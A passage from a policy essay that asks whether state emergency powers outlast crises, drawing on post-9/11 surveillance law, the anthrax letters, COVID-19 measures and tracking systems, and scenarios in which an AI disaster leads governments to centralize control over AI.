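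Leicht suggests reading the weapons and commercial export rules alongside the Defense Production Act and asking how quickly a president could turn a private AI company into a quasi-governmental body. Leicht thinks Biden administration officials have surely done this exercise, and their successors could repeat it. If so, the government already has plans it could use in an emergency, as Higgs would expect.

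AI's dependence on hardware makes these laws easier to enforce. Leading models need many advanced chips, which sit in data centres that use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. Most businesses that use an open-weight model run it on computers rented from a cloud company, and a government can tell a few cloud companies what they may host.

None of this would recover copies that people had already downloaded. That matters for the ratchet because state power begins to shrink back when the crisis fades, and a dangerous open model stays dangerous until defences catch up with it. There would be no surrender to mark the end, as there is in a war, so officials who wanted to keep their powers could truthfully say that the threat was still there.

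It would also be hard to judge whether the controls had succeeded. *Crisis Government's Legitimacy Paradox* (Slate, 2023) considers governments that take drastic action because of a forecast. If the action works, the disaster never happens, so nobody can observe the emergency that would have justified it. If no second AI attack occurred, the controls might have worked, or they might never have been needed.

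### Using AI to keep control of AI

In Higgs's theory, people keep emergency powers in place, and Leicht argues that AI could help them do it. States have controlled some powerful technologies, including missiles and supercomputers, but not others. Printing spread because no government of the time was strong enough to stop it. In the long dispute known as the "Crypto Wars", the US government largely failed to restrict strong encryption because it was too easy to copy.

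Leicht thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it "can be co-opted to entrench control over AI". A government with the most advanced systems could use them to detect anyone developing a rival, monitor how people make and use chips, and speed up its own research to widen its lead. Owning a printing press didn't let anyone stop others from printing. If Leicht is right, efficiency gains might not make AI cheaper and more widespread, as they normally do for a technology, because the government could see cheaper versions coming and block them.

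Using AI for enforcement would weaken the forces that shrink state power after an emergency. Enforcing a ban on private AI projects would normally take thousands of inspectors, whose salaries appear in a budget and who can refuse to cooperate. If AI did much of the monitoring, it might take far fewer. The danger is that a government would need less cooperation from the people it governs, which is also Forethought's concern about robot soldiers.

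But the argument depends on chips remaining scarce and necessary. If better methods let people train dangerous models on ordinary hardware, a government would have to monitor ordinary computers, which is a far larger task and a more visible intrusion. AI could help with the monitoring, but it would also help people evade it. Leicht expects today's most dangerous AI abilities to eventually reach open models on consumer hardware unless someone intervenes, so the government would have to act before then.

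Leicht also writes that many officials would rather not be responsible for every new AI risk, and thinks outside evaluators and civilian agencies could take over some of the intelligence services' work. Both points make lasting state control less certain than the technical argument alone would suggest.

The largest gap in the argument concerns other countries. AI surveillance at home would not stop a foreign laboratory from publishing a model, and many of the leading open models are Chinese. But a foreign rival could make control at home harder to undo. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) introduces research on US–China relations since the 1970s in which each government's expansion serves as a crisis for the other. Under those conditions, governments are less likely to begin shrinking back. An American president who wanted to relax controls on AI would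 have to do so while China's programme was still growing.

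## What followed the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters

The September 11 attacks of 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. Within seven weeks the US government had gained new powers to wage war, collect private records and punish people who held dangerous pathogens. Congress has since let some of the post-2001 powers expire, courts have narrowed others, and at least one remains exactly as Congress wrote it. Comparing these powers helps show what makes a power last, because they all grew out of the same emergency.

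### Section 215 and the phone records

President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The Senate had passed it by 98 votes to 1. Section 215 widened the FBI's power to obtain records in intelligence investigations. Previously, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, could order only a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental companies, to hand over records, and the FBI needed specific reasons to think that the records concerned a foreign agent. Section 215 covered "any tangible things" that anyone held, and the FBI only had to state that it wanted them for a terrorism or espionage investigation.

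Uneasy legislators attached expiry dates, known as sunset clauses, to 16 of the act's provisions, including Section 215. Posner and Vermeule would expect such foresight. But in March 2006, after two short extensions, Congress made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent. Section 215 still had an expiry date, which Congress repeatedly postponed, including by four years in 2011.

The government had meanwhile found a secret use for Section 215. Since October 2001 the National Security Agency (NSA) had been collecting Americans' phone records in bulk on the president's authority alone. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what people said. In May 2006 the government persuaded the secret court to approve the collection under Section 215, arguing that the whole database was relevant to terrorism investigations because some of its records would be. An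 analyst could start with one suspicious number and look up its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If every number had 100 contacts, those three steps could reach a million numbers.

In June 2013 the press published one of the court's orders, which Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. The think tank Brookings says the Snowden disclosures were probably the last time surveillance powers were part of mainstream national discussion. The programme still continued for more than two years. In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 205 against cutting off its funding. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, then reported that it could not find one case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation. A reform bill failed in the Senate in November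 2014.

Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015, which forced Congress to decide whether to renew it. In May a federal appeals court ruled that the section had never authorised bulk collection. The section lapsed on 1 June, and a day later Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which restored the power but banned bulk collection. Phone companies would keep the records, and the NSA would need the surveillance court's approval to obtain those linked to a particular number.

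The NSA discovered that the replacement programme had given it records it had no right to. It deleted three years' worth of records in 2018 and shut the programme down in early 2019. The oversight board found that the programme had cost about $100 million and had only twice given the FBI information it didn't already have. Section 215 expired again in March 2020. The Senate passed a bill to restore it, but President Trump, angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former campaign adviser, threatened a veto. The House dropped the bill, and the law reverted to its narrow form from before 2001, except for investigations already under way.

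This was a real cut in government power, though it took more than 18 years. The sunset clause did little while the programme was secret, because Congress renewed the power. Disclosure alone wasn't enough either, as the votes of 2013 and 2014 show. The cut required both, along with a court ruling and the fact that the programme's defenders could point to almost no successes. The FBI also kept other ways of getting records, including national security letters, which don't need a judge's approval and which another part of the Patriot Act permanently expanded.

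### Section 702 and surveillance of foreigners

Bush had also let the NSA intercept some international calls and emails without warrants. After *The New York Times* revealed this in December 2005, Congress gave much of the programme a legal basis, first in a temporary 2007 law and then in Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008. Exposure of the phone records programme, by contrast, eventually led to a ban.

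Section 702 lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. Instead, a secret court approves general procedures for up to a year at a time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The government had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target writes to someone in the United States, the government collects that message too, and the FBI can search the collected communications for Americans' messages without a warrant.

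When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it restricted the government's power in one way and expanded it in another. It wrote the FBI's internal approval rules for searching Americans' data into the statute, and the FBI's count of these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, before rising to 7,413 in 2025. Goitein (2026) warned in January testimony that the real number may be much higher because the FBI failed to track all its searches. The renewal also let the government compel help from a far wider range of companies, an expansion that the search counts don't measure.

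In April 2026 the Trump administration wanted to extend Section 702 of FISA for another 18 months without reforms, according to CBS News' *Trump signs short-term FISA extension*, but opponents in both parties resisted. Congress extended the law by ten days and then, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026), by six weeks. Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a loyal mortgage official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Democratic support for renewal collapsed, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026), and Section 702 expired on 12 June.

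The surveillance continued after the law lapsed, because the court had reportedly approved another year of it in March and the law allows collection until that approval runs out on 17 March 2027. Six days before the lapse, two Republican committee chairs urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. Leading Democrats on the intelligence committees now want to renew the law before their party takes control of both chambers. In November the intelligence chiefs and the attorney general also asked Congress to restore it. By 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill.

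Both lapses came when politicians distrusted the people who would use the power. In 2020 a president distrusted the FBI, and in 2026 Democrats distrusted the president's choice of intelligence chief. Such distrust can end a power quickly, but it can fade just as fast, especially if officials value the power. McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that, according to the government, more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on material from Section 702. That figure doesn't show how much the agencies could have learned in other ways, but nobody could make a comparable case for the phone records.

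Surveillance also burdens foreigners, who cannot vote in congressional elections. The reform groups' main demand is a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' communications. Even if they win, the government could still search foreigners' messages without a warrant.

### The authorization to use military force

Three days after the attacks, Congress passed an authorization for the president to use force against those responsible and anyone who had harboured them. It had no expiry date and is still in force, although American troops left Afghanistan in 2021. By then presidents had cited it for operations in at least 22 countries, according to a Brown University count in *Looking Back* (Bomboy, 2026). More recently the government has used it to justify strikes in Nigeria on Islamic State, a group that did not carry out the 2001 attacks.

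Courts cut back some of what presidents did under the 2001 authorization to use military force. In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that an American held as an "enemy combatant" must have a chance to contest his detention before a neutral decision-maker. In 2006 it struck down the military tribunals the administration had set up at Guantanamo Bay, and in 2008 it held that detainees there could challenge their imprisonment in ordinary federal courts. None of these rulings ended the authorization. A bill to repeal it, introduced in December 2025, has not moved through the House.

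That same month, 22 years after Saddam Hussein's government fell, Congress did repeal the separate 1991 and 2002 authorizations for the two wars against Iraq. In *Formally ending Iraq wars is a victory for the American people*, Senators Young and Kaine (2026) call these the first war authorizations that Congress had repealed in more than half a century.

Much of the difference from the surveillance laws comes from what happens if Congress does nothing. Supporters of a power that expires have to assemble a majority to keep it, while opponents of a power with no expiry date need a majority in both chambers and then either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Few presidents will sign away their own authority. Repeal may also change less than it seems to, because presidents increasingly rely on their constitutional role as commander-in-chief. Trump, for example, did not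 cite the 2001 authorization to justify military action against Iran.

### The anthrax letters

A week after September 11, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to the television presenter Tom Brokaw and the *New York Post*. Another letter, which investigators never found, probably went to a publisher in Florida. Three weeks later the sender posted two more, to the senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. The letters included the date "09-11-01" and the words "Death to America", which made them look like the work of the hijackers' allies.

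The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) reports that the letters killed five people and made another 17 ill. Robert Stevens, a photo editor at the Florida publisher, died on 5 October. Two postal workers in Washington, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut died over the next seven weeks. About 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and a contaminated mail centre in New Jersey stayed closed until 2005.

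Daschle led the Senate majority, and Leahy chaired the committee responsible for the Patriot Act. Staff opened the letter to Daschle eleven days before Bush signed the act. Congress was therefore legislating during a biological attack, and for years afterwards investigators could not tell whether a foreign state, a terrorist group or a lone individual had sent the letters. Suspicion fell publicly on Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at an Army laboratory, whom the FBI eventually cleared.

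In 2007 investigators traced the spores to a single batch at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases in Maryland, one of the country's main biodefence laboratories. Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked there for decades, had created and maintained the batch. The FBI concluded that Ivins had acted alone. It pointed to unexplained nights he had spent in the laboratory just before each mailing and to questionable samples he had given investigators. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek charges, so no court tested the evidence.

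If the FBI was right, the laboratory's safeguards failed badly for years. According to *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, Ivins had helped the FBI analyse the spores from the letters. In 2003 he received the Defense Department's highest award for civilian staff. When the laboratory barred him from its high-containment rooms in November 2007, he was still certified under the programme meant to identify unreliable staff.

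The Justice Department also proposed a motive. Ivins had spent more than 20 years on an anthrax vaccine programme that seemed about to fail, and after the attacks it was "suddenly rejuvenated". GAO cautions that nobody can establish the motive conclusively because Ivins is dead. In Higgs's theory, interest groups take advantage of a crisis that has already happened. The allegation adds the possibility that someone who stood to gain from the response created the crisis.

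At the FBI's request, a National Research Council committee reviewed the science. It agreed that the FBI had correctly identified the strain but found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from (National Academies, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, 2011). The committee's chair said the science was consistent with the FBI's conclusion "but not as definitive as stated" (Associated Press, 2011). The Department of Justice responded by stressing the rest of the investigation, including more than 10,000 interviews and 80 searches.

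Those positions are compatible, since the committee had reviewed only the science. The case against Ivins is substantial but unproven. It is more certain that the spores ultimately came from a laboratory. Scientists isolated the strain in Texas in 1981 and sent it to the Army's laboratory, and nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of it. But other laboratories also held the strain, so this alone does not show that the spores came from the Army.

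### Tighter rules and more laboratories

Before 2001, federal rules covered the transfer of listed pathogens between laboratories, but not their possession. The Patriot Act made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful purpose, and barred certain people, including some with criminal records, from receiving listed agents. A 2002 law required laboratories to register before holding or using a listed pathogen, to write security plans, and to report any loss. It also required the FBI to check everyone who would have access.

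At the same time, the government began spending about $1 billion a year on new biodefence research, and the number of places that handled dangerous pathogens grew rapidly. Laboratories work at four levels of containment. Level 3 is for germs that can cause serious or fatal disease and may spread through the air, and level 4 is for the most dangerous, such as Ebola. GAO's figures for level 3 cover laboratories registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main regulator for human pathogens:

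| | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered level 3 laboratories | 415 | 1,362 |
| Organisations running them | 150 | 242 |
| People with CDC approval for access to listed pathogens | 8,335 | 10,365 |
| CDC inspectors | 25 | 28 |
| CDC oversight budget | $14.2 million | $12.1 million |

In 2004 there was one inspector for about every 17 of these laboratories, and in 2008 one for about every 49. For most of the previous 50 years, only two organisations in the country had run level 4 laboratories. By June 2009 there were seven level 4 laboratories, and GAO expected 13 once construction was finished.

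These figures begin in 2004 because laboratories did not have to register fully until November 2003, so they can't show how many people had access before the attacks. Some organisations counted each room as a laboratory, while others counted a whole suite as one. The number of people with access rose by about 24 percent, far less than the number of laboratories. Rhodes (2007), in *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories*, told Congress that the growth was partly a response to new infectious diseases, so the anthrax letters weren't the only reason for it.

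Nobody was in charge of the expansion. Each agency built what it thought it needed with the money Congress had approved. GAO surveyed 12 federal agencies and found that none was responsible for tracking all the country's high-containment laboratories or knew how many there were. The registration rules applied only to laboratories with listed pathogens, so others with similar equipment could operate without registering. GAO later reported that the government still had not put one body in charge of the whole system.

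Even registered laboratories could hide problems. In 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a disease that can cause long fevers, after being exposed to it in the laboratory. Federal inspectors visited within days and noticed nothing. The rules required the university to report the infection, but it did not. As with the phone records, an outsider exposed what official overseers had missed. The infection came to light a year later only because a watchdog group had obtained documents under the state's freedom of information law.

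GAO thought the risk from insiders might rise as more scientists acquired the necessary skills. But it also noted that Ivins, if guilty, was one culprit in about 60 years, during which several thousand people had similar opportunities. A federal advisory board found little evidence that screening staff for reliability could predict who would become a threat, and some scientists told GAO that intrusive screening damages morale. The new laboratories also served a purpose, since developing a vaccine or a rapid test requires studying the disease.

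The government restricted who could legally hold dangerous pathogens, then spread the hazard by paying many more institutions to work with them. A government could do the same with AI after a disaster. It might ban the release of powerful models, then give copies to dozens of agencies, contractors and universities so that they could build defences. Each copy would need protection from both outsiders and authorised users. The response to one disaster would then have created the conditions for a controlled technology to escape.

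### Where the comparison with AI fails

Like model weights, pathogens can be stolen while the original appears untouched, because a thief can take a tiny sample and grow more. GAO therefore judged complete inventory control impossible with the technology of the time. But a thief still needs equipment, skill and time to produce and spread a pathogen, and almost none of these to copy a model.

The 2002 rules worked by registering a limited number of laboratories whose stocks were hard to obtain elsewhere. A similar system might suit the weights of closed models, which a few companies hold. It could do very little about downloaded copies of an open-weight model, because there is no short list of holders to register.

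Each anthrax victim carried spores of the same strain, which investigators could eventually compare with laboratory stocks. An attack planned with AI might leave no comparable evidence. Even with the spores, the FBI took about six years to focus on Ivins. A government that had to decide on AI controls within weeks of such an attack would probably know even less about its source than the little Congress knew in October 2001.

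September 11 is an extreme case. A foreign enemy killed thousands of people in one morning, on live television, and most Americans agreed on who was responsible. An AI misuse disaster might be smaller, slower or domestic, and people might not agree on whom or what to blame. The anthrax letters killed only five people, but we can't tell how the country would have reacted to those deaths alone, because the letters came within weeks of September 11 and seemed to be part of the same campaign.

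The burden would also fall on different people. Foreigners bore much of it after 2001, as targets of surveillance or prisoners at Guantanamo Bay, and most of them had little influence in Washington. Controls on open-weight models would fall heavily on American companies, researchers and customers, who have lawyers and representatives in Congress. They would have a better chance of getting the controls rolled back, unless the government could present the models as a foreign threat. That would not be difficult, because so many leading open models come from China.

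## Which COVID-19 powers and surveillance systems outlasted the pandemic

Unlike the post-2001 powers, COVID-19 restrictions applied to almost everyone, and nearly every government faced the emergency at once. According to *As many state of emergency declarations during the first wave* (2021), governments declared as many states of emergency in the first wave as in the preceding decade, partly influenced by their neighbours.

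People often use "emergency powers" to mean several things that can end at different times. A state of emergency is only the declaration. A legal power is permission to do something specific, such as tracking phones, and can also come from an ordinary law. A data system is the app or database used to exercise that power. Hungary's emergency ended in 2026, but parliament kept many of the rules made under it. In Israel, a phone-tracking law expired, but the database behind it stayed.

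### How many governments broke the rules

Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021) at the V-Dem Institute scored 144 countries from March 2020 to June 2021 on seven kinds of violation, including discrimination, abusive enforcement, restrictions on the media and emergency measures with no time limit. A lockdown didn't count against a country if it was proportionate and temporary. The table shows how many countries fell into each category near the start of the study, at its end, and in each country's worst quarter.

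| Violations of democratic standards | Second quarter of 2020 | Second quarter of 2021 | Worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 34 | 13 |
| Minor | 31 | 49 | 30 |
| Moderate | 59 | 42 | 57 |
| Major | 37 | 19 | 44 |

Thirty-five democracies committed moderate or major violations at some point. Belgium and the United States were among them, both at the bottom of the moderate range. Media restrictions were the most common type of violation, and 98 countries imposed major ones for at least one quarter.

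The number of major violators fell by almost half while the pandemic was still going on, which is evidence against a strong ratchet. But the data end in June 2021, when many countries still had measures without an end date, so they can't show which measures outlasted the pandemic. Average scores also barely improved in Asia and the Pacific or in the Middle East and North Africa.

International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that studies democracy, found that 61 percent of countries had adopted measures that were worrying by its own criteria by the end of November 2020. By then, governments had lifted half of the states of emergency. That figure doesn't show how many ended on time, because a government can renew an emergency many times before lifting it.

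Thirty-three of the 47 jurisdictions in Lex-Atlas: Covid-19's *Emergency Powers Dataset* (2023) declared a national emergency, and most of those declarations expired automatically unless renewed. The time limits ranged from 15 days in Portugal to six months in Finland, while Brazil's emergency lasted until the World Health Organization ended its own. Courts could still review public health measures in all but six countries.

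The effect of such safeguards depended on who operated them. Houlihan and Underwood (2021), in *Emergency Law Responses and the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that oversight by courts and legislatures generally worked in democracies but was often weak or absent where democracy was already declining. In El Salvador, judges ruled three times against President Bukele over arbitrary detentions. Bukele defied the rulings and later had the judges removed.

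### Emergencies in Hungary and the American states

Hungary's government declared a "state of danger" in March 2020, on top of the migration emergency it had kept since 2015. The declaration let it override laws by decree. Parliament soon agreed that the decrees could stay in force until the state of danger ended, and let the government decide when that was. *Pandemic and Constitutional Degradation, a 'Long Covid' Effect* (La Placa, 2025) reports that the government ended the state of danger in June 2020, declared a second in November, and in January 2021 ended that one and declared a third on the same day.

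On 24 May 2022 Hungary's parliament amended the constitution so that a war in a neighbouring country could also justify a state of danger. That day the government declared one over Ukraine (Decree 180) and then ended the pandemic emergency (Decree 181). Parliament then extended the new emergency by up to 180 days at a time. The expiry dates did not restrain the government, because the ruling party had a two-thirds majority and had packed the constitutional court. In February 2026 the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026), a human rights group, was still complaining about decrees that had nothing to do with the war.

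Hungary's emergency ended after the opposition party Tisza won the April 2026 election. Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar, asked the outgoing government to extend it until 31 May. At least 160 emergency decrees were still in force and would lapse with it. The government refused, according to Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026), so the new parliament turned the decrees into ordinary law at its first sitting. That law took effect on 14 May, as the emergency ended.

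The surviving rules include a subsidised fuel price, a cap on profit margins, and a pause on loan repayments for some farmers. Parliament also kept simplified administrative procedures and some energy supply measures, according to DLA Piper's *Regulatory updates from Hungary* (2026). In November the European Commission acknowledged that the emergency regime had ended but said other concerns about corruption safeguards and judicial oversight remained, according to EconoTimes' *Hungary Ends Emergency Rule as EU Flags Unfinished Reforms* (2026).

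The power to rule by decree, the most dangerous part of the arrangement, is gone. Orbán's opponents kept the rest because, after six years, too much depended on the decrees to drop them all overnight. That reason is more mundane than any in Higgs's account of who defends emergency programmes.

American governors ended their COVID-19 emergencies without extending them to a new crisis, though many were slow to do so. Every state declared an emergency in 2020. Alaska and North Dakota were the first to end theirs, on 30 April 2021, according to Ballotpedia's *COVID-19 emergency orders still active in 25 states* (2022). In February 2022, emergencies were still active in 12 of the 14 states where Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers, compared with 8 of the 23 where Republicans did. The virus can hardly explain a gap that large. By May 2023, no state had an active emergency,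 according to the Network for Public Health Law's *State Emergency Declarations* (2023).

Pennsylvania went further in May 2021, when its voters approved constitutional amendments limiting the governor's power to rule by decree. The governor's office ended the crisis with less emergency power than it had before. *Pandemic power grabs*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, holds up the amendments as a model for other states.

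### Contact-tracing data in Singapore and Australia

Singapore's TraceTogether system recorded which people had been near one another, and a companion system, SafeEntry, logged the places they visited. To encourage people to join, the authorities stressed they would use the data only for contact tracing. In January 2021 a minister disclosed that the police could obtain the data under ordinary criminal investigation law, and other ministers confirmed that the police had already done so in a murder case, the South China Morning Post reported.

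After a public outcry, Singapore's parliament passed a law within weeks that limited police use of TraceTogether data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and rape. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the programme, said he deeply regretted the anxiety his mistake had caused (Siew, 2021, *Restrictions on use of TraceTogether data are good*). Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says the police never asked for the data again (*Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data*).

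The law also required the government to stop collecting data and delete what it held once a minister decided that the systems were no longer needed. That decision took effect on 5 January 2024, almost three years after the law passed. By 1 February officials had deleted the data and dismantled the servers, according to Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024). The police will keep the records from the murder case indefinitely, in case someone challenges the conviction.

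Public anger led to limits on police use of the data, and the government eventually deleted it under the deletion clause. The clause set no fixed date, so the timing depended on the government's good faith.

While investigating the fatal shooting of a biker gang boss at a Perth speedway in December 2020, Australian police also obtained COVID-19 check-in records for 2,439 racing fans. The state premier had promised that only contact tracers would see such records. *Police seize on COVID-19 tech to expand global surveillance* (Burke, Federman and colleagues, 2022) reports that officers eventually solved the murder with footprints, phone tracking and a confession. Legislators in two other states, Queensland and Victoria, later tightened the rules on police access.

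These disputes arose because the authorities could get the data. The contact-tracing app for England and Wales, by contrast, used a design from Apple and Google that kept the record of encounters on people's own phones. Because there was no central list of who had met whom, the police had nothing to request, and a later government would have had nothing to search even if it had broken a promise or amended the law. The app closed in April 2023.

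### Phone tracking in Israel

Israel used a counterterrorism system to trace COVID-19 contacts. For nearly two decades, its telephone companies had been giving the Shin Bet, the internal security service, records of communications that included phone locations but not what people said. In March 2020 the agency began using the system to identify phones that had been near those of infected people. Nobody could opt out, and the system worked on basic phones as well as smartphones.

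Israel Democracy Institute's *The Collapsed Bridge Loan* reports that the first searches had no legal basis and that the government issued emergency regulations about a week later. In April the High Court required legislation, and in July parliament passed a law that allowed tracking only while new cases exceeded 200 a day. CTV News' *Israeli court limits use of spy agency to track virus cases* reports that parliament first approved the tracking for three weeks, then repeatedly extended it.

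The Lincoln Daily News (2021) reported that by March 2021 the judges feared a temporary measure was slowly becoming permanent. They left the law in place but limited tracking to infected people who refused to cooperate with investigators. The law expired that July.

When the omicron variant appeared in November 2021, the government revived the tracking within days, under regulations that lasted five days. It had rehearsed this in a pandemic drill only weeks before. The court upheld the regulations because they were brief and narrow, and later that day the government said it would not extend them. Although the court had slowed and narrowed the tracking, opposition from legislators ended it. Officials gave professional reasons for the decision, but the Israel Democracy Institute thinks opponents from several parties in parliament deterred them.

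In May 2021, during unrest around the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, the Shin Bet used its COVID-19 tracking technology to send threatening text messages to people it suspected of violence. Civil rights lawyers think hundreds of people received them, including some who had only been working nearby. In 2022 the attorney general upheld the technology's continued use as a legitimate security tool, but admitted that some messages had gone to the wrong people.

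The Shin Bet built this system for security work long before COVID-19, although Burke and colleagues present it as a pandemic technology turned to other purposes. Most Israelis first learned of the database in 2020, when a newspaper described it during the dispute over contact tracing. In an opinion reported by Ynet, the judge Isaac Amit worried that this publicity would make the system less useful against terrorists.

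### China's health codes

China required people in most cities to carry an app that displayed a coloured code. A green code let them board trains or enter supermarkets, while a red one could confine them at home. In June 2022, customers of four rural banks in Henan province, who had been unable to withdraw their savings since April, planned to protest in the provincial capital, Zhengzhou. Their codes turned red, including those of some who had just tested negative.

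An official inquiry found that 1,317 depositors had received red codes. According to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*, the city disciplined five officials and said two of them had ordered the codes without authorisation. It did not explain how health officials had obtained the banks' customer lists. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reported that some depositors' codes turned red again three weeks later.

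The codes largely disappeared only when the government ended its zero-COVID policy in December 2022, after the largest public protests in decades. China's telephone companies switched off a national travel-tracking app and promised to delete the data. Guangdong province announced that it would delete the records behind its local codes, but some other regions planned to keep theirs to support digital government, according to Cai, in *What does China plan to do with mountain of personal health code*. The same South China Morning Post article mentions a 2021 cabinet document that required health codes to be destroyed or "properly handled" once the pandemic ended, wording vague enough to allow either choice. China had also announced plans for a universal electronic health code for every resident by 2025, according to Radio Free Asia's *China can still use big data to control citizens*.

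### What would carry over to an AI emergency

John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the internet watchdog Citizen Lab, told Burke and colleagues that anything that increases a state's power to monitor individuals is "a ratcheting system" and very unlikely to go away. The pandemic did not support this well as a general rule about crises. Singapore is a clear counterexample, and most formal emergencies ended. The claim was more accurate where a second crisis arrived before emergency powers lapsed, as in Hungary, and where the government kept the data, as in parts of China. Even there, some of the growth in state power might have happened without COVID-19, since both governments had been extending their control for years.

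Higgs thinks familiarity makes each new expansion easier, but in Israel it also made opposition easier. The government turned to phone tracking much more readily the second time, and opponents, who knew the arguments by then, stopped it in five days.

Restrictions on AI would probably be harder to shed than lockdowns. A lockdown takes money and freedom from nearly everyone, so pressure to end it builds quickly. A surveillance system costs little to keep, and most people in it never notice. If a government started monitoring who rents large amounts of computing power, the system would resemble Israel's use of telephone company records more than Singapore's app, because cloud companies already keep records of their customers. The government could leave the monitoring running after the emergency law expired, and people would have no app on their phones or other daily reminder of it.

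COVID-19 also had case counts, which let Israel write a threshold into law, and an international body that could declare the emergency over. An AI emergency would have neither, and each more capable model could provide a new reason to extend emergency powers, much as the war in Ukraine did for Orbán's government. Legislators could set an end date and require a vote to go past it, but in Hungary such votes did not end the powers until the majority changed.

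The design of England's contact-tracing app would be difficult to copy for AI monitoring. The app could warn people without telling the government who they were, but monitoring for dangerous uses of AI is meant to identify particular users, so someone has to be able to look them up. Companies could hold the records and release them only under a court order, as American phone companies did after 2015. That would make abuse harder, but a frightened legislature could remove the requirement.

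## Whether a mid-sized AI disaster would bring good rules, overreaction or neither

A disaster is unlikely to bring emergency powers over AI unless it frightens people and they blame AI for it. Such an event would be a "warning shot", a sign of worse to come. *What happened*, an account of a hacking incident in July 2026, calls a warning shot "clean" if AI is unambiguously at the centre. Some warning shots do little damage, but a mid-sized disaster might kill hundreds of people or cut off a region's electricity, though governments could still respond.

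Some people expect governments to respond well to a mid-sized AI disaster. In NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI, reports that the head of one AI company privately said "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because governments would then regulate. Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* explains the executive's reasoning: a company that stopped alone would go out of business, so a government has to make them all stop, and the executive doubts that any government will do so before a disaster. This explains why governments might act, but it doesn't show that they would choose good rules while frightened.

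Others expect overreaction. Drago and Laine think some warning shots would make centralizing policies possible, and *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* describes how this might happen. The Project for the New American Century, a think tank, had been calling for regime change in Iraq since 1997. George W. Bush campaigned for president on a "humble" foreign policy, and before September 11 the group's allies were one of several factions in his administration. Iraq had nothing to do with the attacks, but they seemed to confirm the faction's view that rogue states were dangerous, and the faction came to dominate. The public wasn't asking for an invasion before the administration began to argue for one. Similarly, a terrorist attack with AI could empower people whose main worry is something else, such as AI escaping human control, and they might carry out their policies badly.

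A third group expects little change, or blame that falls on something else.

### What has to happen before an event changes policy

Researchers who want a halt to the development of more powerful AI have listed eight conditions for a disaster to bring good rules. The disaster has to be likely, and it has to happen early enough for governments to act. It has to make a strong impression, come suddenly, and surprise people. People have to believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did, and they have to turn against AI development instead of demanding more AI for protection. Finally, someone has to have a workable policy ready.

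The researchers graded several scenarios on the first seven conditions. A pandemic caused with AI's help would easily make an impression, but people might never connect it to AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a virus designed with AI might look natural. If the attacker had used a closed model, the company's records could reveal it. But the company might not have kept them or might hide them, and the attacker could have split the work among several accounts. If the attacker had run an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer would have no records. Even if investigators proved AI's role, AI would probably also be helping to develop the vaccine, which would be a reason to build more AI.

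An attack on power or fuel supplies would be easier to trace. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, and drivers queued to panic-buy petrol. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 had cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but it drew little attention outside the security profession. The public seems to react more to disruption of daily life than to the attackers' technical skill. But people already expect cyberattacks, so they may get used to a gradual increase. If a hostile state were responsible, people would direct most of their anger at that state.

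The researchers judged military uses of AI least likely to provoke a backlash, because an army that sees AI work well wants more of it. They conclude that there may never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response.

These grades are judgements, and the researchers set a high bar: they count a response as adequate only if it stops the race to build superhuman AI. A weaker response could still bring AI under lasting central control. For example, a government could react to a pandemic by taking over the leading laboratories and telling them to build defences as fast as possible. That would not meet the researchers' standard, but it would centralize AI.

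### Chernobyl and Three Mile Island

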